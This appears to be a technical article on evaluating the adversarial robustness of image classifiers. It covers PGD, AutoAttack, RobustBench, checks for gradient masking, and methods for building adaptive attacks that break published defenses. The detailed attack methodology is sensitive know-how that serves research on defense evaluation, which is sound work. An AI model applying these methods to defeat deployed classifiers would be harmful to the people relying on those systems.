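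Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 1,000 steps of PGD with seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. The loss tended to level off early at every step size, below the value their adaptive method reached. Across a larger set of models, the best fixed step size varied between classifiers, so an evaluator can't copy it from another paper.

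### When the cross-entropy loss loses its gradient

Most PGD attacks maximise the cross-entropy loss. A classifier gives each class i a score zᵢ, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest one. It converts the logits into probabilities $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and cross-entropy is −log p_y, where y is the true label. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y)$$

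Each term pushes the image towards one wrong class, in proportion to that class's probability. If the classifier is almost certain of the right answer, these probabilities are all close to zero.

Multiplying the logits by a large constant m makes a classifier almost certain of its prediction. It also multiplies the logits' gradients by m, so the size of the cross-entropy gradient is at most m(1 − p_y) times the largest difference between the original logit gradients, where p_y is the probability of the true class after scaling.

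| Multiplier m | Logits | Predicted label | 1 − p_y | m(1 − p_y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 1, 0 | cat | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 50, 30, 10, 0 | cat | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 500, 300, 100, 0 | cat | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁵ |

The order of the logits never changes, so every image keeps its predicted label and true robust accuracy stays the same. Rounding, however, weakens the attack. Single-precision arithmetic, which most networks use, can't represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵. In the last row the computed gradient is exactly zero, so its sign is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. Without rounding, a smaller gradient would not affect an ℓ∞ attack, because the sign function discards the gradient's size.

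Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD hardly affected the model until they divided its logits by a constant. With cross-entropy loss, even their improved version of PGD lowered accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%. With a different loss function, the same attack lowered it to 41.16%.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

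Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that the evaluator would not have to choose a step size or a loss. Its first two attacks use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. APGD starts with steps of 2ε to explore widely. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss
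- the last check left the step size unchanged, and the best loss has not improved since then

To satisfy the first condition, at least 15 of the 19 steps between the first two checks must raise the loss. Otherwise, APGD halves the step size. After halving, it continues from the best image so far. At ε = 8, the step size starts at 16 and would end at 0.0625 if APGD halved it at all eight checks. Each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move, which steadies the search while the steps are large.

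The first attack is a single untargeted APGD run on cross-entropy. The second uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Its basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

where π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the largest and third-largest logits. The loss becomes positive only when a wrong class overtakes the right one. For the cat above it is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying the logits by 100 gives −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100), which is still −0.5. An older alternative, the CW loss of Carlini and Wagner, uses only the difference between the two logits. It does not fade as the classifier grows more certain, but its value still depends on the multiplier.

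In Croce and Hein's comparison, the choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Across 43 models, the most reliable fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy loss left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Switching only the step-size rule, to APGD, lowered this to 54.00%, while switching only the loss, to DLR, lowered it to 50.47%. Making both changes lowered it to 48.53%.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which aims at one wrong class t at a time:

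$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}$$

An untargeted attack tends to push the input toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest, which may not be the easiest one to reach. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 48.41% under untargeted APGD with DLR and 35.93% under the targeted version. For the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy fell only from 46.03% to 44.28%.

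The third attack, FAB, searches for the nearest adversarial image instead of the highest loss. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. The attack succeeds if the nearest adversarial image it finds is within ε of the original. FAB also uses gradients, but it computes them from the logits, so it can work where the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is zero.

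Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random, reads the model's output scores, and keeps a change only if it brings the image closer to being misclassified, for up to 5,000 queries. It is usually the weakest of the four attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but useless gradients don't affect it. It was the strongest of the four against k-winners-take-all, a defense that makes the classifier discontinuous.

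### Combining the attacks

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The table shows the results, as accuracy in percent, for five of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested. The perturbation limit was 8/255, except for level-set training, where it was 0.031.

| Training method | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
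|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Level-set training | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Training with a substitute for cross-entropy | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

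For bilateral adversarial training, robust accuracy under the combined attacks is 1.84 points lower than under the best single attack, because the attacks broke partly different images. One attack is not enough, as the last model in the table shows. It would have looked far more robust than any of the others under cross-entropy alone, but its robust accuracy is zero. Across all 49 models without random components, targeted APGD was the most dependable attack and was always less than 12 points behind the best one. The largest gap was 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB.

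To save computation, each attack runs only on the images that survived the previous ones. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) counts the forward and backward passes needed for one image that survives to the end: 200 for the first APGD run, 1,800 for the targeted runs, 2,727 for FAB and 5,000 for Square Attack, or 9,727 in total. If all 10,000 images survived, the evaluation would take about 97 million passes. But the network of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies 1,286 images before any attack, and the first attack breaks another 4,239. The accuracies in the table imply that the full evaluation takes at most about 44 million passes. A more robust model takes longer to evaluate because more of its images go through all four attacks.

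On many adversarially trained networks, the last two attacks, FAB and Square Attack, add little or nothing. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) proposes a fast training method that reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and reports that neither attack broke any image that had survived APGD. But an evaluator can't know this before running them. If Square Attack does break many images that survived APGD, the gradients are probably misleading.

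### Nine target classes, and how MALT chooses them

By default, the targeted attacks try the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, so the default covers them all. On Tiny-ImageNet it covers 9 out of 199, or 4.5%. The first APGD run and Square Attack can still reach the other classes because they accept any wrong label, but the targeted attacks, which are the most dependable part of AutoAttack, never try them.

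The highest logit doesn't always mark the class that is easiest to reach. For a linear classifier that predicts class ℓ, the ℓ2 distance from the image to the boundary with class j is

$$\frac{z_\ell-z_j}{\lVert\nabla z_j-\nabla z_\ell\rVert_2}$$

The numerator is the logit gap to close, and the denominator is how fast a change in the image can close it. Suppose one class trails by 2 with a gradient difference of length 1, and another trails by 3 with a length of 3. Their distances are 2 and 1, so the second class is closer despite its lower logit. MALT (Melamed et al.) computes this ratio for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and runs APGD towards the nine with the smallest ratios.

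The ranking is a rule of thumb, partly because the ratio is exact only for linear classifiers. Melamed and colleagues argue that networks are almost linear over the short distance to an adversarial example. They prove a version of this for two-layer networks under simplifying assumptions, and their measurements on large robust models are mostly consistent with it. Their derivation also uses the ℓ2 distance, while their experiments use ℓ∞ limits, for which the matching formula would divide by the sum of the absolute gradient differences.

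In the paper's tests, MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke and a few more, including ImageNet images for which the successful target class had only the 18th- or 52nd-highest logit. But it gained only 0 to 0.07 points on four CIFAR-100 models (at most seven images out of 10,000) and 0.02 to 0.06 points on five ImageNet models (at most three out of 5,000). The bigger benefit was speed. MALT was about 3.5 times as fast as AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and five times as fast on ImageNet.

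These results suggest that AutoAttack's nine targets are usually enough even with 100 or 1,000 classes, so using only nine probably weakens the attack little on Tiny-ImageNet for ordinary adversarially trained models. On CIFAR-10, MALT can only change the order of the targets. Much of MALT's speed comes from leaving out FAB and Square Attack, which is risky on an unfamiliar defense. All nine models in the comparison came from the top of RobustBench, where models with misleading gradients are rare.

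To check the effect on Tiny-ImageNet, an evaluator can target all 199 wrong classes on a small sample. This takes 39,800 passes per surviving image instead of 1,800. For 500 survivors, that is about 20 million passes, less than half as many as the CIFAR-10 evaluation above.

### The gap between PGD and AutoAttack

When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, they used it to re-evaluate more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models without random components, all but one had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than in the original paper. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its original evaluation used an attack with 180 restarts that required much more computation. Robust accuracy was more than 10 points below the originally reported figure for 13 models and more than 30 points below it for eight.

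The corrections also changed the ranking. Among the CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the one with the highest published robust accuracy fell from 68.7% to 36.45% under AutoAttack. That put it below Mądry and colleagues' network, which used plain adversarial training and fell from 47.04% to 44.04%.

These models are old, but the gap persists. In their supplement, Mehouachi and Jabari report that one training method reaches 51.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure is an average over three seeds. This gap of almost nine points is larger than most improvements that new defenses claim.

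No standard correction converts a PGD result into an AutoAttack result. In the table above, going from APGD with cross-entropy to the full ensemble lowers robust accuracy by 0.7 points for the network of Mądry and colleagues and by almost 30 points for the one with bilateral adversarial training.

### Different code for the same attack

Attack libraries provide ready-made versions of FGSM, PGD and APGD, but two versions with the same name don't always perform alike. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the original code. Each implementation could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The implementations were tested on five CIFAR-10 models, and those that performed better were also tested on four ImageNet models.

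They scored each attack over a range of limits. Let ρ be the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ the limit at which the best attack on each image, out of all those tested, has broken every image. If A is the area under the curve of measured accuracy from 0 to ε₀ for one attack, and A* is the same area for the combined best attacks, the score on that model, called optimality, is

$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^{*}}$$

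An attack that matches the combined attacks everywhere scores 100%. If clean accuracy is 80% and the combined attacks lower it linearly to zero, the average accuracy is 40%. An attack that leaves an average accuracy of 48% then scores (80 − 48)/(80 − 40), or 80%.

For APGD on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ limits, the original code scored 97.5% and the version in ART, a widely used library, scored 77.5%. In the straight-line example, a score of 77.5% would mean that measured accuracy was nine points too high on average. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to a default setting in ART, which starts the search from five random points instead of one. The extra starts used up the allowed passes before the attack had tried smaller limits. Part of the gap therefore comes from the benchmark's cap on passes, and an evaluator who attacks at a single limit without a cap may see a smaller gap.

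Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, report a larger drop for the same library, from 90.9% to 26%. Those figures are for ℓ1 limits, which restrict the sum of all the changes, so they don't apply to the usual CIFAR-10 test.

The original code is not always the safest choice either. On ImageNet under ℓ∞ limits, the original, which defaulted to cross-entropy loss, scored 39.1%, while the version in another library, AdvLib, which defaulted to DLR loss, scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues also report programming errors, including attacks that crash on certain labels or when some images survive the first step.

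Before attacking a new defense, an evaluator can test the installed code on a public model with a known score. AutoAttack should reduce the accuracy of the network released by Mądry and colleagues to about 44.04% on the full CIFAR-10 test set. If accuracy only falls to 50%, the code or its settings are wrong. In AttackBench, no single attack matched the combined result of the attacks on every model, which is another reason to use an ensemble.

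### How to read RobustBench

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on submitted models and publishes the results. It accepts only defenses on which a standard attack like this is likely to work. It excludes models whose gradients with respect to the image are generally zero, models that use randomness when they classify, and models that run an optimisation loop on every input. Each of these features makes gradient attacks harder or slower without necessarily making the model more robust. A purification defense that adds random noise to the image can't enter the list, so readers can't infer anything about its robustness from its absence.

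The leaderboard has three columns for attack results. "AutoAttack robust accuracy" is the model's accuracy against the standard attack ensemble. "Best known robust accuracy" is the lowest accuracy recorded under any attack, including attacks run by the model's inventors or outside researchers, and RobustBench ranks models by this figure. The third column uses AutoAttack's warnings to flag entries whose AutoAttack result may be unreliable.

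In the copy of April 2026, the CIFAR-10 list for ℓ∞ has 99 entries, one of them an ordinary network at 0.0%. The best known accuracy is below the AutoAttack figure for 16 of them. Eleven of these come from inventors who added another targeted attack to AutoAttack, and the differences are only 0.01 to 0.13 points. The other five are larger:

| Entry | AutoAttack | Best known | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
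| k-winners-take-all | 18.50 | 7.40 | 11.10 |
| Neural ODE | 71.28 | 64.20 | 7.08 |
| MeanSparse, smaller network | 72.08 | 68.94 | 3.14 |
| MeanSparse, larger network | 75.28 | 73.10 | 2.18 |
| MixedNUTS | 70.08 | 69.71 | 0.37 |

All five add something unusual to the network or combine several networks. RobustBench marks only the first two as potentially unreliable, so a model without a warning can still have a score that is two or three points too high. The column reads "unknown" for 32 entries, mostly older ones.

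Equal figures in the first two columns may only mean that nobody has submitted a stronger attack. One entry allows a stricter check because its network, a small one trained for provable robustness, has a certified accuracy of 32.24%. AutoAttack measured 32.64%. True robust accuracy must lie between the two, so AutoAttack overestimates it by at most 0.4 percentage points. That is a very good result for AutoAttack, though a network built to be easy to certify may also be unusually easy to attack.

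The top entry in the April 2026 copy is a WideResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained with 300 million synthetic images. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, and the copy records no lower robust accuracy and no warning for it. The network of Mądry and colleagues ranks 79th. The larger MeanSparse model has a higher AutoAttack score than the leader but ranks second because a stronger attack reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

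None of the entries in that copy comes from a paper published after 2024. A newer method may do better but not have been submitted, so a method that beats the leaderboard may not beat all published work.

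## Checking whether an attack has failed

A model that stays accurate under a standard attack may be robust, or the attack may have failed because the model's gradients were misleading. Several checks help distinguish these cases, and most take far less computation than a full evaluation. Their results are easier to interpret with an understanding of how a defense can make gradients misleading.

### Three causes of gradient masking

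Some networks learn misleading gradients during training. In other defenses, the design makes gradient masking unavoidable. Athalye and colleagues call this "obfuscated gradients" and identify three causes.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step of the defense has no useful derivative or because of numerical errors. With ten levels, thermometer encoding turns a colour value of 0.69 into 1111110000, and it gives the same code for every value above 0.6 and up to 0.7. The derivative in that range is zero, so PGD does not change the value. But a perturbation limit of 0.031 lets the attacker raise 0.69 to 0.721, which flips the seventh digit. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) avoids this problem by replacing the step with a smooth substitute when computing gradients.

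Some defenses act randomly when they classify, for example by resizing the image or switching off neurons at random, which makes their gradients stochastic. Suppose the gradient for one colour value is +3 on half of the random draws and −1 on the other half. The average is +1, so the attacker should raise the value, but an attack that uses one draw per step lowers it half the time. The average of ten draws is positive about 95% of the time. Averaging gradients in this way is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

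Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense applies a network many times, feeding each output into the next round. The gradient of the whole computation is the product of the derivatives from every round. If each of 200 rounds halves the gradient, about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ of it remains, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. If each round doubles it, the result is too large to represent. PixelDefend, which rebuilds each image with a generative model before classifying it, has this problem. Its inventors dismissed gradient attacks on the whole system, partly because of vanishing gradients, and claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating through the long computation, and their attack reduced accuracy to 9%.

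### Five checks for any attack

The evaluator first raises the perturbation limit until a working attack must succeed. At an ℓ∞ limit of 1 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, an attacker can replace any image with any other, so robust accuracy is zero. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every image solid grey, so robust accuracy is at most 10% on the CIFAR-10 test set and at most 0.5% on the Tiny-ImageNet validation set. If PGD leaves 30% accuracy at a limit of 1, it has missed adversarial examples.

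The attack needs enough steps to use the larger limit. Twenty steps of 2/255 can't move a colour value by more than 40/255, so a failure at a limit of 1 with those settings isn't evidence of a problem with the gradients. Measuring accuracy at several limits in between can also reveal a failed attack. A larger limit allows every image that a smaller one allows, so accuracy should never rise as the limit increases. If accuracy is 55% at 8/255 and 57% at 16/255, the attack at 16/255 failed on some images where the attack at 8/255 succeeded.

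Next, the evaluator plots accuracy against the number of attack steps. The curve should level off, and if accuracy is still falling at the last step, the attack stopped too early. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a step size of 1, the attack may need up to 1,000 steps. Carlini notes that a larger limit requires more steps and a larger step size requires fewer. A level curve is weak evidence on its own, because accuracy also levels off when PGD cycles without making progress.

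An iterative attack should also beat a single-step one. If FGSM breaks more images than PGD, PGD is probably stuck. The test-time defense of Ma and colleagues, which did better under AutoAttack than under FGSM, fails this check. Carlini suggests looking for the cause by plotting the loss after each step for a single image. If the attack doesn't make progress on most steps, a smaller step size may help.

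The fourth check compares gradient attacks with attacks that don't use the defended model's gradients. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a gradient attack should do at least as well. Gradient attacks did worse on the level-set model, where Square Attack beat APGD with cross-entropy, and on thermometer encoding, where transferred adversarial images beat the inventors' gradient attack.

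Carlini recommends starting a transfer attack from a model as similar as possible to the defended one, such as the same network without the added defense. A strong adversarially trained network is also worth trying, and images that fool several source models transfer better. The source model should misclassify the images with high confidence. He also suggests running random search on about a hundred images, with a few hundred thousand random changes to each. If random noise fools the defended model on an image where PGD failed, the gradient attack needs improvement.

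A defense can pass this check because the black-box attack is weak too. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) warns that this can happen with randomised ensembles that mask gradients. For example, Square Attack can't reliably identify which changes help when the model's scores are random.

Finally, the evaluator plots the loss around a few images. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) plots the loss at x + αd₁ + βd₂ over a grid of α and β, where d₁ points towards an adversarial example and d₂ is a random direction at right angles to d₁. An attack can follow a smooth slope, but it gets no direction from a flat surface and gets stuck on a spiky one. Redrawing the plot with the defense's random draws fixed shows whether randomness causes the spikes, as it largely did for the defense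 in that paper. A smooth plot is only weak evidence that the attack is working, because it covers just two of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

### AutoAttack's warning flags

Since September 2021, AutoAttack has run its own checks for cases where the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient, according to the copy of its documentation at Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Two of the resulting warnings concern randomness and zero gradients, either of which can make APGD fail.

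RobustBench also flags a model when Square Attack finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks, which automates the fourth check. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) points out that this can miss flawed evaluations, because adversarial examples are even harder to find without gradients. The leaderboard offers some support for this, since three of the five entries whose scores fell most under stronger attacks had no warning.

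### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues look for the cause of a failure in the attack's own progress. They define six indicators, each with a fix.

| Failure | What triggers the indicator | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it gives an error | BPDA |
| Stochastic gradients | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image | EOT |
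| Wrong image returned | The attack passed through an adversarial image but returned one that isn't adversarial | Keep the best image found |
| No convergence | The last ten steps supply at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a larger step size |
| Non-adaptive attack | The image fools a substitute model but not the defended one | Attack a loss that includes every part of the defense |
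| Attack stuck in a bad region | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

The evaluator starts by checking the first two indicators on about ten images, since a full attack is pointless if the gradients are useless. After fixing any problem, the evaluator runs the attack on all the images, checks the next three indicators and repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and nothing explains why, the evaluator tries it on a small sample without a limit.

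Pintor and colleagues were the first to describe the third failure, which they found in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. The code returned the last image of the search even if only an earlier one had fooled the classifier. In the original attack on k-winners-take-all, this happened on 23% of the images. Keeping the best image would have lowered the measured accuracy from 67% to about 44% without extra computation.

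They then repeated the evaluations of seven defenses, using 100 images for each. The limit was 8/255 for CIFAR models and 0.5 for MNIST models. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Defense | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
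| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One detector from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection, a detector | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

Some of the fixes were simple. The original evaluation of the diverse ensemble used ten steps of PGD, and a hundred steps were enough to break it. Defensive distillation makes the network's outputs so confident that cross-entropy gradients can't be computed reliably, so the fix was to use the logits directly. JPEG compression is not differentiable, so the original evaluation attacked the network without it and then tested the resulting images on the network with compression. Pintor and colleagues instead used BPDA and a loss that favored confident errors. Their text gives the resulting accuracy as 0.01%, but their results table gives 0.01 as a fraction, which is 1%.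 The 1% figure must be the correct one, because accuracy on 100 images can't be 0.01%.

APGD did better than the original attack in most of these tests, but neither of its losses was reliable. With DLR loss, the detector from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" kept 68% accuracy because the attack could not avoid being rejected. Deep neural rejection tends to give all classes nearly the same score, so the denominator of the DLR loss becomes tiny and the attack stalls. Cross-entropy worked well on both detectors but failed on defensive distillation.

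The indicators flagged no problems in two sound evaluations, one of an ordinary network and one of an adversarially trained network. They were less informative on six robust models taken from RobustBench and one paper's own code. On each of these, APGD with no limit on perturbation size failed on at least two of ten images, and Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. That conclusion may be too harsh. For one of the six, the model from "Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness", Pintor and colleagues measured 55% to 59% robust accuracy on 100 images. A copy of the leaderboard on Carlini's website, *Initial Query*, lists that model at 59.53%, with no lower figure from any other attack. An attack that fails with no limit has a problem, but its result at 8/255 may still be close to the truth. The failure is more worrying for the one model on which the unlimited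 attack failed on all ten images, since that model also kept 90% accuracy at 8/255.

### The binarisation test

All of these checks look for signs of trouble. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. Their test turns the classifier into one with only two classes, hence the name binarisation. For each test image x, the procedure is as follows:

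1. Draw 999 random images well inside the limit around x and label them, together with x itself, as class 0. Draw one image at a corner of the allowed region, where every colour value has changed by the full ε, and label it class 1.
2. Run all of these images through the defended network up to its last layer, and record the features that the last layer would receive.
3. Train a new linear last layer to separate the two classes. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
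4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover a similar range to the original ones, and shift its decision boundary close to the planted image.
5. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from x, and record whether it finds any image that the classifier assigns to class 1.

The planted image is within the limit, so an adversarial example exists for every image that remains in the test. The layers below the last one are unchanged, so they still mask the gradients if they did before. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95.

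A high score is weak evidence that an attack works if adversarial examples are so common that any attack would find one. The evaluator therefore also tries about as many random changes as the attack makes queries. The test gets harder with more class 0 images and easier with more planted adversarial images. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. The attack fails the test if no version gives a near-perfect score, or if random changes score about as well as the attack.

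One of their examples shows why the test's difficulty matters. Against a defense that restricts the network's inner features, accuracy was 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. Moving the decision boundary closer to the planted image lowered the test scores of PGD and APGD, while FAB still found an adversarial example every time, a difference that an easy version of the test would have hidden.

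Defenses that detect and reject adversarial images need two tests. The detector must accept the planted image in the regular test and reject it in the inverted test, where the attack must look for an image that gets rejected. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one of these tests by luck, but it should not pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. Eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those defenses, so the test confirmed what they had found. The other two had no published break:

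- A defense that uses a teacher network to guide training scored 0.04. Its evaluation code had left batch normalisation, which rescales signals using statistics of the current batch, in training mode, so the model changed during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues corrected this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The test score rose to 1.0 and robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.
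- ML-LOO, a detector, scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one, because the original attack ignored the detector. An attack on both parts scored 0.99 and lowered accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move the classifier's prediction away from its original prediction instead of the true label, so it corrected the mistake on some misclassified images. The test can't detect this error because its two-class classifier always starts with the right answer. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time and the researchers could not make the test harder. More recently, Zhang and colleagues found that the original evaluation of "ensemble everything everywhere" passed on only 60% of attempts.

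Four of the stronger attacks that had broken these defenses also failed the test. Because the defenses were already known to be weak, these low scores suggest only that an even stronger attack exists. The test suits networks with a linear last layer, but adapting it to other classifiers can take some work. A nearest-neighbour classifier needs a different construction, and building one may be impossible for some generative classifiers.

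### What a passed check leaves open

Zimmermann and colleagues compare a robustness evaluation to a mathematical proof. An error in one line invalidates the proof, even though the theorem may still be true. Similarly, a failed check is a reason to distrust the reported accuracy, but only a stronger attack can show that the defense is weak.

Passing a check is weaker evidence than failing one. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masked gradients: single-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, attacks with no limit on perturbation size don't always succeed, random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, and raising the perturbation limit doesn't make attacks more successful. They cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but later papers treated the absence of all five signs as evidence that a defense was sound.

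Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, describe a counterexample to the checklist. Parametric noise injection adds random noise inside the network and learns how much to add during adversarial training. Its inventors had reported none of the five signs on the checklist. Popovic and colleagues trained it on 100 ImageNet classes at a limit of 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, the network had 50.94% accuracy without noise and 60.60% with it, so anyone who trusted the checklist would have credited the noise with a gain of almost ten points. When Popovic and colleagues averaged the gradient over 25 random draws, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than that of the network without noise. They relied on the inventors' checks and did not repeat them on their ImageNet networks, so the passed checks and the drop in accuracy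 come from different models.

Carlini and colleagues say much the same about their own, longer checklist. They expect some completely ineffective defenses to satisfy every item, and note that some of the strongest defenses do not.

### Gradients that look meaningful

A network can have meaningful-looking gradients without being robust. Researchers sometimes support a claim of robustness by starting from a blank image, following the gradient towards the class "cat" without any limit, and showing that the result has recognisable ears and whiskers. Adversarially trained networks often produce such pictures, while the gradients of ordinary networks usually look like noise. Zhang and colleagues cite ME-Net and "ensemble everything everywhere" as defenses that have meaningful-looking gradients but are not robust, and reduced the second to about 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

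A picture made with no limit on the perturbation shows that the gradient points in a sensible direction over long distances, but the loss may still be too spiky for PGD to climb within 8/255 of a photograph. The picture also doesn't show how far the image has to move before the label changes. For example, if a linear classifier labels an image x "cat" when w·x + b is positive, the gradient of that score is w everywhere. If w looks like a cat, the gradient always does too. An ℓ∞ attack with limit ε can still shift the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values in w. If the 3,072 values in w have an average absolute value of 0.01, a limit of 8/255 allows a shift of up to 0.96, enough to change the label of any cat photograph that scores 0.5.

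### Automated screening in Auto-ART

*Auto-ART* proposes screening for gradient masking before running any computationally intensive attack, and reports that its screening detects 92% of known cases. That figure comes from twelve configurations, and the main threshold was chosen to reach that rate on the same twelve. The main measure is the average size of the loss gradient, and values above 0.1 count as a warning. A defense whose gradients are all zero would score 0 and raise no warning on this measure, although zero gradients are one of the clearest signs of masking.

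The preprint also tests the screening on ten RobustBench models, and at least three rows of its table don't match the leaderboard:

- It credits a score of 71.07% to "Pang2022", while CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, which lists leading RobustBench results, gives 71.1% to Peng et al. 2023.
- It describes the model with 60.27% as a ResNest, while the leaderboard copy in *Initial Query* lists a WideResNet-34-10.
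- It gives 64.58% for the WideResNet-28-10 from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, which RobustBench lists at 60.73%.

The model with 60.27% is one of the two that the screening flagged for gradient masking. The leaderboard copy shows no reliability warning for it and no lower accuracy under any other attack, so the flag may be a false alarm.

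## Building an attack for a particular defense

When the checks suggest that a standard attack has failed, the evaluator has to build a better one, which rarely takes new mathematics. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defenses with known techniques, and they described their failed attempts along with the attacks that worked. Earlier papers had usually shown only the final attack, so readers could copy it but couldn't see how to find one for a different defense.

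### From the source code to a working attack

Each of the thirteen defenses needed its own attack, but the work followed roughly the same order:

1. Read the code and list every operation between the input image and the final label.
2. Find the operation that stops the standard attack.
3. Remove that operation, or replace it with a smooth substitute, when computing gradients.
4. Choose a loss that rises only as the defense gets closer to misclassifying the image.
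5. Attack all the components together.
6. Test the resulting images on the unmodified defense.

Reading a defense's code can reveal details that the paper leaves out. "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", which proposes a detector, used its own version of PGD that omitted the sign function. The size of each step therefore depended on the size of the gradient, which for cross-entropy ranged from about 1 on uncertain predictions to 10⁻⁵ or less on confident ones. At a limit of 0.1, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with a loss based on logits. Tramèr and colleagues found this gap suspiciously large, read the code and discovered the missing function.

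Listing a defense's components helps most when the defense is complicated. One generative classifier uses three networks, random sampling and a detector, and scores each class by adding four terms. Existing attacks could not reduce its accuracy to zero even at a perturbation limit of 25/255. Tramèr and colleagues compared the four terms across classes and found that only one varied much. PGD on that term alone, with more random samples, lowered accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

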